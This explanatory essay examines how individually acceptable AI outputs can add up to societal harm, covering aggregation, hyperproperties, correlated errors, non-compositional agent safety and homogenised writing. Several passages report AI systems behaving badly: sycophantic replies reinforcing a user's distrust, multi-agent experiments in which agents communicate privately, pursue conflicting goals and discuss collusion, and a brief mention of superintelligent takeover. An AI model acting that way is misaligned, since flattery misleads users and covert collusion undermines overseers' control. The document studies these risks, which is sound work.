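# How individually harmless AI outputs add up to societal harm

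## What the claim says and where it comes from

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots mostly judge safety one conversation at a time, checking each answer for dangerous instructions, falsehoods, abuse or bad advice. But some effects of AI on a society depend on how many people receive an answer, how alike the answers are, and what people do after years of receiving them. Some researchers now argue that these effects can be seriously harmful even when a careful reviewer would approve every answer.

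In a hypothetical country short of 40,000 accountants, a million school leavers ask the same AI assistant in one year what they should study. Using accurate figures on wages and vacancies, the assistant tells each of them that accounting is a good choice. A careers adviser who read any one of these answers would find it accurate and well reasoned. The first 40,000 students to follow the advice fill a real shortage, but if one in ten follows it, 100,000 people train for those 40,000 jobs and other professions lose recruits they need. No single answer causes the surplus, and changing any one of them would not prevent it.

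An interaction is one conversation or task between a user and an AI system. An output is individually harmless if a well-informed reviewer who saw only that interaction would rightly accept it. Aggregate harm is harm that depends on the number, similarity, order or combination of outputs, and that nobody can find in any single one. The definition limits the reviewer to one interaction because someone who knew that a million students had received the same advice might well object. She would be objecting to the assistant's response policy, the rule by which it answers every request of that kind, rather than to the particular answer.

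### How developers judge single interactions

In the usual training method, people (or another AI model working from written guidelines) compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer fits a scoring function to these judgements, then adjusts the chatbot to raise its average score. The score is r(x, y), where x is the prompt, together with any earlier conversation, and y is the answer. The average covers many prompts, but each term in it depends on only one prompt and its answer. Unless the developer deliberately builds in something else, an answer gets the same score whether one person receives it or a million do.

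Training also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Whether it refuses depends on the wording of the request and on what the user has already written. Developers often add classifiers, separate models that estimate how likely a prompt, a draft answer or a whole exchange is to break a rule. The system blocks the text if that estimate is above a set threshold.

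Before release, testers run the model on large sets of prompts and count the unacceptable answers, while red teams (people whose job is to provoke bad behaviour) look for ways around the safeguards. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that output tests often have a clear target and a repeatable scoring procedure. Measuring what happens to users over months is harder, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a duration, and each choice is likely to be disputed. Lengthening a test conversation does not remove this difficulty if the scorers label only the final answer.

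Some checks do look at more than one answer. Tests for bias compare a model's answers to prompts that differ only in a detail such as a job applicant's name, so they can catch a fault that no single answer shows. Some developers also study patterns across many users' conversations after release. But the decision to release or block an answer generally depends on that answer and the conversation around it.

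### Multiplied failures and aggregate harm

The claim about harmless outputs is different from the claim that rare failures add up at large scale, though the two are easily confused. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful and that people hold 100 million conversations a day, with one answer in each. That makes 100,000 harmful answers a day. This is a serious problem but a familiar one, because each of those answers contains a fault that a reviewer can recognise, an engineer can reproduce, and a classifier can learn to block in similar answers. Total harm is the number of answers times the failure rate times the average damage per failure, so cutting the failure rate to a tenth would cut the harm to a tenth, and a perfect filter would eliminate it.

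In the accountancy case the failure rate is already zero and a filter has nothing to remove. Better answers could even make the glut worse, since students would have more reason to trust them. (Why safety in the parts does not in general carry over to the whole is a formal question, with a literature of its own.)

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, draws the same contrast for public institutions. Alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended, can deal with a single toxic output but not with a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions to an agency that has the staff to read only a few thousand. According to the draft, some aggregate effects come from cost and scale and would persist however well developers aligned their models. Others may come from alignment itself,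 because tuning a model to satisfy users can reinforce what they already believe, and filtering its answers can narrow the range of opinion. By describing these mechanisms, the draft establishes that a harmless output can be part of a harmful pattern, but it leaves open how large such harms are.

Real cases will not always fall clearly on one side. A reply that flatters the user a little has a small fault that only a strict reviewer would mark. The stricter the reviewer, the more of the problem consists of ordinary failures that someone can catch one by one. In the accountancy case, however, even the strictest reviewer would find no fault if they saw only one conversation.

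### Three directions of accumulation

Harm can build up across users when many people receive similar answers to similar questions. In the accountancy case, this can happen even if each student uses the assistant only once. The harm depends on how similar the answers are and how large a share of the population acts on them. If the assistant had spread its recommendations evenly over ten professions, each as short of staff as accounting, 10,000 of the 100,000 students would have gone into each, and there would have been no glut.

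Harm can also build up over time for one user. Li and colleagues describe a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and avoids prohibited content. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account and learn which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds it hard to consider others. Counting replies would not capture this, because the replies change one another's effect. Repetition can make a claim more believable. A request for personal information has more effect once the user trusts the system, and details shared for separate purposes reveal more when the system combines them. The order of replies also matters, since a later reply can undo an earlier mistake.

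Li and colleagues offer this as a scenario to investigate, and the studies they cite only partly support it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI (one that agrees too readily) affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different types of chatbot and conversation for four weeks and found no significant effect of either. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so unhappiness may just as easily have led to heavier use as resulted from it. Repetition can also benefit people, as it does in teaching.

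The remaining direction runs across systems and institutions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine an agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule and verifies every commenter's identity, so nobody can pose as many people. Officials have been using the comments' coherence, style, structure and volume as rough signs of how much the public knows and cares. Once citizens write with AI help, those signs no longer mean the same thing. The agency misreads the public, even though every comment is admissible and may express its sender's real opinion. If the comments came from a dozen models made by different companies, no developer would have more than a fragment of the pattern, whereas in the accountancy case a single developer has all the conversations.

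### Earlier forms of the idea

The economist Alfred Kahn named the general problem in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, until May 1959. According to Futility Closet's retelling, *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. Each of these choices was sensible, and none noticeably affected the railway's income. But the railway had to make one large decision based on all of them, and it closed the line, to the dismay of the people who had been travelling by other means. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns their choices into some large outcome X, the same hundred would not necessarily have voted for X. He proposed a test for such cases, which was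 to ask residents how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges exceeded what the residents had been spending on fares, the closure was a market failure.

AI differs from the Ithaca case in one somewhat encouraging way. Ithaca's travellers made their choices separately and nobody could revise them all, but a developer can revise a response policy for every user in a single update if it notices the need.

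Thomas Schelling, also an economist, studied what happens when people react to one another's choices. In his best-known model, published in 1971 and revisited in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), households of two groups occupy squares on a board. Each household is content if at least roughly a third of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise it moves. Each move changes both the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it enters, which may prompt further moves. The board usually ends up far more segregated than any household wanted. Predicting this result requires tracing how the moves affect one another, because adding up the households' preferences would not reveal it.

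Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, applied this kind of thinking to AI policy. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories, they argued, direct attention to the last step before the harm and to the one person or system responsible for it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example was the European railway network in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on a prominent account this contributed to a war that many of the participants entered for defensive reasons. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. In many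 such situations, a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. It is then more useful to ask why the situation had become so dangerous than to ask what triggered the harm.

The accountancy case fits that description, but structural risk is the wider category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking system because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors. The pressure on the engineers was structural, but the harm came from a single unsafe system, and an inspector could have found the fault by examining that car.

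The word "structural" may also understate people's responsibility. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, said the word suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That seems fair for a continent's railway timetables, but less fair for a response policy that one company wrote and can rewrite, once the company has reason to suspect the policy's effects.

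The most dramatic version of the claim comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens economic, political and military systems until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

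Her claim is stronger than the one about harmless outputs. The disruptions in her main scenario, set in 2040, include propaganda, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, most of which a reviewer would recognise as harmful in themselves. The outcome she describes is the collapse of civilisation, whereas a society can recover from a glut of accountants or a misinformed agency. Someone can therefore doubt the accumulative hypothesis and still accept that harmless outputs sometimes add up to harm. They can also accept this while doubting the related literature on gradual disempowerment, which concerns the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more work and more decisions.

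### The dispute over the word "safety"

Some critics would accept that such effects occur but object to calling them a safety issue. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), a paper at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, traces how the meaning of "safety" has widened, without saying whether this is progress. It starts from the definition used in safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

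Others whom they quote are less neutral. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency that protects workers from physical injury also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. The worry is partly practical. A field that takes on every social problem may do none of its work well, and engineers can't test for safety if the word covers everything.

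Part of this objection does not apply to aggregate harm, because concept creep is about which harms count, while accumulation is about how a harm comes about. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a million patients that a certain drug would suit them, supplies run out, and the people who need the drug most go without. This is harm to human health in the oldest and narrowest sense, even though no individual answer was at fault. The objection is stronger when the harm is a fall in the variety of public opinion, which no engineering standard would have called a safety matter.

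For cases of that second sort, whether anyone is checking arguably matters more than what the work is called, since an ethics department or a statistics office could do it just as well. But the name can still have consequences. Fearnley and Habli argue that the boundaries of a field affect which risks get priority, where the funding goes and who has to answer for the results. In a company where only the safety team can hold back a release, an effect outside that team's definition of safety may go unchecked. Fearnley and Habli ask researchers, policymakers and practitioners to be explicit about which conception of safety they are using. Li and colleagues make a more specific request, asking providers to state which outputs, patterns of use, populations and periods their safety evidence covers. A company could publish such a statement without first settling what "safety" means.

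## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

To compose things is to combine them into a whole, such as two programs that exchange messages or a year of conversations with one assistant. A property composes under a given way of combining parts if the whole must have the property whenever every part does. "Contains no peanuts" composes under mixing, because a mixture of peanut-free ingredients is peanut-free. "Weighs less than a kilogram" does not compose, and neither does "is safe to swallow", since two medicines that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Whether safety composes therefore depends on which safety property is meant and how the parts are combined.

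### Properties of a run and properties of a system

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a precise account of what checking parts separately can establish. It describes a run of a computer system as a trace, the sequence of states the system passes through, and the system as the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if every trace in T belongs to P, written T ⊆ P. One example in the paper is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file, which an inspector can check by looking at each run separately.

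We can treat each chatbot conversation as a run, which makes "No conversation contains instructions for making a nerve agent" a trace property. If reviewers check every conversation correctly and find no violation, the whole set satisfies the rule, however large it is, because T ⊆ P means only that every run in T is also in P.

A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so it applies to T as a whole. Suppose a company promises that the average wait across all requests will stay below one second. A run with a two-second wait is compatible with the promise if most waits are short, but not if most are long, so nobody can judge that run without knowing about the others. By contrast, Clarkson and Schneider point out that a promise to keep the average wait within each run below one second is only a trace property.

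Variety of opinion is a hyperproperty too, and the proof is short. Suppose that voters ask an assistant about a proposed tax, and that we want its answers to cover a reasonable range of positions. Imagine a test that judges one answer at a time and passes every answer in a collection exactly when the collection is varied enough. Take a varied collection, in which every answer must pass, and keep only the answers that oppose the tax. Each of them has already passed, so the smaller collection passes as well, although it has no variety left. No such test can exist. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, used the same reasoning to show that certain secrecy requirements are not trace properties. (A set records only which answers are possible, whereas variety among real users also depends on how often each one occurs. The argument works equally well for lists with repeats.)

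It follows that filtering can do damage that no filter would detect. Removing runs from a system never breaks a trace property, because the remaining runs were all acceptable, but it can break a hyperproperty, which depends on the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, but if a programmer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Similarly, a developer who removes a chatbot's clumsier answers to a political question makes none of the remaining answers worse, but may leave users with only one position.

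Violations of some requirements can't be seen in any single run but can be seen in a small group of runs. Clarkson and Schneider define a k-safety requirement as one whose violations always show up in some group of at most k runs. They prove that checking such a requirement is equivalent to checking an ordinary trace property on k copies of the system running side by side. A bias test that compares two answers is roughly the case k = 2. No such k exists for a requirement on an average, such as the company's promise to keep its mean response time below a second. However long the waits so far, enough quick responses later will bring the mean back below a second, so no finite set of runs proves that the company has broken its promise for good. The company could promise an average for each month instead, but then an inspector would need the whole month's records.

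### Who asked, and how often

Even a complete set of transcripts can leave out something important, such as whether many people asked a question or one person kept asking it. Suppose an assistant with no memory receives the same question 1,000 times: "My sister hasn't replied since yesterday. Is she angry with me?" Each time, it kindly and sensibly answers that people are often busy and a day's silence means little. If 1,000 people each ask once, they have ordinary worries, but someone who asks 1,000 times in a month may need a different kind of help from another reassuring reply.

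A single-transcript test reads one transcript and returns a verdict that depends only on that transcript. Both cases produce the same 1,000 transcripts, so any such test, however sophisticated, returns the same 1,000 verdicts in each, and any decision based only on those verdicts is also the same. Reading all the transcripts together would not distinguish the cases either, unless something links each transcript to the person who wrote it.

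A set of answers can be harmful when spread across many users, even if it would be harmless when given to one. An AI that recommends accounting to 1,000 students can contribute to a glut of accountants, which it could not cause by giving one student the same advice 1,000 times.

The proof assumes that the transcripts are identical. In practice, someone asking for the four-hundredth time might mention the earlier conversations, or the assistant might remember them. A developer could also group its usage logs by account. Each of these would reveal the repetition, but only by adding information from outside the single conversation.

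### Sums that cross a threshold

The accountancy case is a sum of this kind. If S people follow the advice and there are K jobs, the surplus is max(0, S − K), which is zero until S exceeds K. The same advice can therefore do good or harm depending on how many other people follow it, and a careers adviser who reads one conversation cannot know that number.

The threshold can also be a matter of ability. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, imagines a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but would give up on one built from software they do not know. An assistant explains the architecture, helps them interpret logs and adapts existing code to the new environment. Each kind of help is permissible, and programmers ask for it every day, but together the replies may make the attack feasible. Unlike in the accountancy case, somebody who read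 all the group's conversations in order might well guess what they were planning.

### Correlation

A second medical opinion is worth having because the second doctor may be right where the first is wrong. Correlation between their errors reduces that benefit, and a standard formula from statistics gives the size of the reduction. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance σ² (the average squared distance from its mean), and each pair has correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the average of all n estimates is

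σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The variance of the average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². When ρ is 0, this equals σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as more people join. When ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many people take part.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent estimates that would carry as much information. With ρ = 0.3, ten estimates are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, a hundred to about 3.26, and a million to about 3.33, so a million consultations provide little more information than a hundred.

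A test that scores estimates one at a time can measure σ² but not ρ. Two groups of advisers could get the same score on such a test even if errors cancel out in one group and not in the other. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and experiments are needed to find how similar real models' errors are. The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair, but people who use the same model presumably err together more often than people who use different ones.

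Correlation makes mistakes more likely to happen together, without changing their average number. Suppose 1,000 banks each assess a new kind of loan, and each has a 1 per cent chance of badly underestimating the risk, so that on average 10 will get it wrong. If their errors are independent, the number will almost always stay below about 20. If all the banks rely on one system and share its errors completely, there is a 99 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

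Whether independent or shared errors are worse depends on how the damage grows with the number of mistakes. A banking system that could absorb 10 failures but not 1,000 would be much safer with independent errors. If each mistake does the same damage regardless of the others, the expected damage is the same either way, and a shared error has the advantage that engineers can correct it everywhere once they find it.

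### Joint dependence

Some harms arise only when several parts are combined. Clarkson and Schneider use the example of a system that splits a secret into shares. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. The system picks a random digit, say 4, as one share. The other share is the digit that must be added to 4 to get 7, ignoring any tens, so it is 3. Every secret from 0 to 9 would produce a given share with equal probability, so a reviewer who inspects each released share separately will correctly conclude that it reveals nothing. But anyone who has both shares can add them to recover the secret.

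Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a result of this kind about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as search or email. He represents an agent by its set of capabilities and adds rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities can obtain that one". Applying the rules until they add nothing new gives every capability the agent can reach. An agent is safe if none of these is on a list of forbidden capabilities.

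According to the theorem, two safe agents can become unsafe when they pool their capabilities. The proof requires only two permitted capabilities, a forbidden one, and a rule by which the permitted two together yield the forbidden one. If each agent has a different one of the permitted capabilities, they can apply the rule only together. For instance, one agent might be able to read a company's customer records and another to send messages outside the company. Together they could leak the records, which is forbidden.

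If every rule had only one precondition, two agents together could reach only what one of them could already reach alone, so two safe agents would always make a safe pair. Spera reports that rules with several preconditions are common, with at least one involved in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections of multi-tool work. That figure measures how often tools depend on one another, not how many of the combinations are dangerous.

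Spera concludes that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee that the whole is safe. This is right for the check he defines, which is whether a component can reach something forbidden by itself. A stricter check can rule out some harms from combined components. If the company bans every agent from sending messages outside, no combination of agents can leak records that way, and an inspector can verify the ban one agent at a time. However, the company also loses the harmless uses of outside messaging.

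### How new is the theorem?

To Spera's knowledge, the theorem is the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional where capabilities depend on one another jointly. The general phenomenon is much older. In the 1980s, security researchers wanted to connect computers that handled both secret and public data without letting users with low clearance learn anything about the secret inputs. Some connected systems failed one formal version of this requirement, nondeducibility, even though each component satisfied it. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) addressed this problem and proposed a different condition, restrictiveness, that does compose. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reported that connecting systems that meet this condition produces another system that meets it.

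In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied a secrecy condition that several practical programming tools enforce. They showed that two systems can each satisfy this condition and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

The idea that safety is non-compositional predates 2026, and Spera concedes part of this himself. In his discussion of earlier work, he writes that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of capabilities for decades. He claims novelty for the application to AI agents and for the methods he builds on the theorem, and that narrower claim may well be correct. McCullough's result, which Spera's discussion omits, is different because it concerned secrecy rather than which capabilities a system can reach.

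### Privacy harm from lawful steps

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of joint dependence. Someone tells a friend a secret, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest repeats it to the first person's employer. Each conversation may be unremarkable, but together they reveal the secret to the person who least should have heard it.

KC and colleagues call this a compositional privacy harm and define it by three conditions. Each step must be lawful in itself. Each must also be necessary, so that removing or changing it would have prevented the harm. The whole chain must take the information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting or a law that protects it, and have a real effect on that person. They distinguish this from cumulative risk, where a reviewer could find some weakness in each step, as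 with two systems that both have poor security.

The necessity condition holds for the dinner party but not for the accountancy case. The employer would have heard nothing if either the friend or the other guest had kept quiet, whereas withholding advice from one student in a million would barely change the surplus. A harm that depends on a chain can therefore be stopped at several points, although the people at those points have no particular reason to stop it.

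KC and colleagues also describe a version with AI. A cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare an old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot drafts answers that don't mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The survivor submits them, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the applicant as a higher risk.

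This version is a less clear example of an individually harmless output. KC and colleagues consider the objection that the chatbot's use of its notes already breaks the rule that companies may use personal data only for compatible purposes. They reply that "personalised assistance" is a broad enough purpose to cover it. But a lawful draft can still be poor help, and a reviewer who knew the insurance rules might object to the hospital visits after reading the questionnaire session alone. Their appendix describes a different case, in which the insurer's system does have direct or indirect access to the chatbot's model or memory. The faulty step seems even easier to find in that case. Both cases are hypothetical.

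Such chains also run through single products, because different companies often supply the parts. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside company's classifier interprets these together as a crisis. The employee's passing stress then leads to a formal report. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors who test each component separately will miss such effects, while those who test only the finished product may see the report but not learn what caused it. The classifier arguably made a mistake, but its developer might never reproduce it without the other company's database.

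### Feedback

How engineers connect the parts can matter as much as what the parts are. McLean compared systems that run side by side, systems in a chain (where one passes its output to the next), and systems in a loop, where some output comes back as input. The secrecy properties he studied generally hold in the side-by-side and chain arrangements, but not in the loop. One such requirement, non-interference, is that secret activity has no visible effect on users with low clearance. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that if every part meets this requirement and there is no feedback, the whole system meets it too. They also gave a method for building loops that preserve it.

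A conversation is a loop too, because each reply influences the next message. Suppose a user is angry with a colleague, the anger in a message is measurable, and each of the assistant's replies expresses 95 per cent of the anger in the message it answers. The user reads the reply as agreement and writes back with 10 per cent more anger than it contained. Each round then multiplies the anger by 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045, and after 16 rounds it has doubled. With another user, who matches the tone of each reply, the factor is 0.95 and the anger fades. The assistant follows the same rule in both cases, and a reviewer of any single reply would see it calming the user down. Real conversations are less regular, but the example shows why testing the assistant alone cannot show whether the loop is safe.

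Großmann's example of feedback is predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues analysed in a 2018 study. Police who go to an area observe more crime there. The software learns from those observations and sends more police to the same area, where they observe still more. According to Großmann, the study found that this feedback can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately. Each record is correct, but where the police collect records depends on the software's earlier predictions.

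### Alignment at each level of organisation

Großmann uses cases like these to argue that alignment does not compose, so a group of aligned models is not necessarily aligned. Developers usually treat alignment as a property of one model. He reasons that if this property is supposed to justify releasing the model, it must still hold when the model interacts with others. If researchers need a separate notion of alignment for groups of models, the original guarantee has not carried over. The same problem arises when a group of models deals with people and institutions, so he concludes that someone has to establish alignment afresh at each level of organisation.

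He cites four experimental studies of groups of AI agents. In his account, De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position, and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite position. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for its AI assistant. These organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them communicate privately. Some agents then pursued conflicting goals and the group performed worse, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do so. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decisions.

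Großmann admits that these studies use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This gap is serious because the ethical lapses in Shen and colleagues' organisations, for instance, could come from small faults in the individual models that a stricter reviewer would have caught. The result on ordering is harder to explain by such faults, because the models and prompts stayed identical, so the difference must have come from the arrangement. But this result shows only that the arrangement affects the decisions, not that the altered decisions were harmful.

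The argument from levels does not depend on these experiments. It concerns only whether safe parts guarantee a safe whole, and the lack of a guarantee does not make failure likely. Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will mediate. Großmann agrees about the mediation, but replies that institutions also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and may create new risks in doing so. How often that happens is an empirical question that neither side can settle by argument alone.

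### When safety does compose

Großmann writes that alignment "does not generally compose", and the word "generally" is important, because some protections do. The clearest example is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It lets the holder of a database publish statistics with random noise added, so that no published result depends much on any one person. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set R of possible results,

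Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. If the holder publishes two results with independently drawn noise, the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply to e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the privacy losses add up. The holder can therefore set a total budget of ε = 1 in advance, divide it among ten releases of 0.1 each, and then refuse further questions.

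A single published figure cannot show whether the method behind it was differentially private, since a careless method could have produced the same number. Yet combining differentially private methods gives a method that is also differentially private. McCullough's restrictiveness likewise cannot be determined from a single run, but it still holds when restrictive systems are connected. So even when a requirement cannot be checked from single outputs, engineers may still be able to build safe wholes from safe parts, if they can check the rule each part follows.

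The budget works only if someone tracks the total loss. If two companies hold data on the same person and each uses ε = 1, that person's total loss can reach 2, even though each company has kept to its own limit. The addition rule still holds, but nobody enforces a limit on the sum.

Safe parts make a safe whole only under certain conditions, which depend on how the parts combine. If a requirement applies to each conversation separately, the whole meets it when every conversation does. If contributions add up, each part needs a numerical limit, the limits must sum to less than the threshold, and someone must track the total. For example, suppose a million students ask an assistant for career advice, one in ten follows it, and there are 40,000 accounting jobs. The assistant could recommend accounting to 400,000 of them and just fill the jobs. This limit applies to the assistant's policy for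 responding to all the students, since a single answer either recommends accounting or does not.

Where many judgements are supposed to make a result reliable, the correlation between their errors must stay low, and checking this requires at least two judgements on each of a set of cases. For joint dependence, the parts taken together must contain no dangerous combination. In Spera's model, checking a given group of agents is quick. An inspector pools their capabilities, applies the rules until nothing new appears, and looks for anything forbidden. Listing every dangerous combination in advance can be much harder, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. Both tasks require knowing every rule by which capabilities combine, which is difficult outside a closed system.

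For feedback like that in the angry conversation to die down, the combined multiplier around the loop has to stay below 1. Half of that multiplier comes from the user, so a developer would have to measure both what the replies contain and how people respond to them.

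## How similar answers narrow opinion, writing and decisions

An experiment with short stories gave the first clear evidence that AI can improve each piece of work while making the collection more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write eight sentences for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to one of three groups. One had no AI help, one could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for a single three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had help.

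The ideas made individual stories better. Stories by people who could ask for five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher on novelty and 9.0 per cent higher on usefulness than stories by unaided writers. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its readers and how publishable it seemed. For people with access to a single idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 per cent. Most of the benefit went to people who had done badly on a short creativity test, which asked for ten words as different in meaning as possible. The best scorers gained almost nothing.

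Doshi and Hauser measured how alike the stories were by converting each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. On this measure, multiplied by 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. The unaided writers' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these shifts amount to about 11 and 9 per cent of that range.

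Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use the AI, but the more writers use it, the narrower the range of stories becomes. Someone who read only one of the stories would have no reason to complain. But the experiment sent GPT-4 the same prompt for every request on a given topic, which may exaggerate the similarity. People normally write their own prompts and can ask for something stranger if they dislike the answer. The experiment also covered only very short stories by people who were mostly not professional writers, so it is better evidence that AI makes stories more similar than of how much more similar it makes them.

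### Why models give typical answers

For this effect to occur across a society as well as in an experiment, a model's answers have to be fairly typical, many people have to receive them, and those people have to adopt some of what they read. The effect grows if the results then become training data for later models and examples for other people.

A language model first learns to predict text, in which common ideas usually outnumber unusual ones. Preference training, which teaches the model to earn a high score r, can narrow its answers further. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In theory, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

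Suppose a model is equally likely to compare time to a river or a glacier, and the scoring function gives the river 1.2 and the glacier 1.0. With β = 0.1, this small difference multiplies the odds of the river by e², or about 7.4, so the model now chooses it 88 per cent of the time. If people on average like the two metaphors equally, the model's answers have become less varied without becoming better liked.

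Some evidence suggests that scoring functions do contain unjustified differences of this kind. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Automatic scores matched the average human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations tend to be lower in any group whose members differ little. Wu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. According to the summary in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), they found that the code a model wrote varied less than the code in its training data, and that the narrowing was worse in models with preference training.

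### How alike the answers are

Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o, an American one, used several of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary iPhone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

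Jiang and colleagues compare these figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a rough length and a tone even if their ideas differ. Using some of the original answers, they examined pairs that responded to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 per cent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times as high, but the gap is much smaller than the original comparison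 implied.

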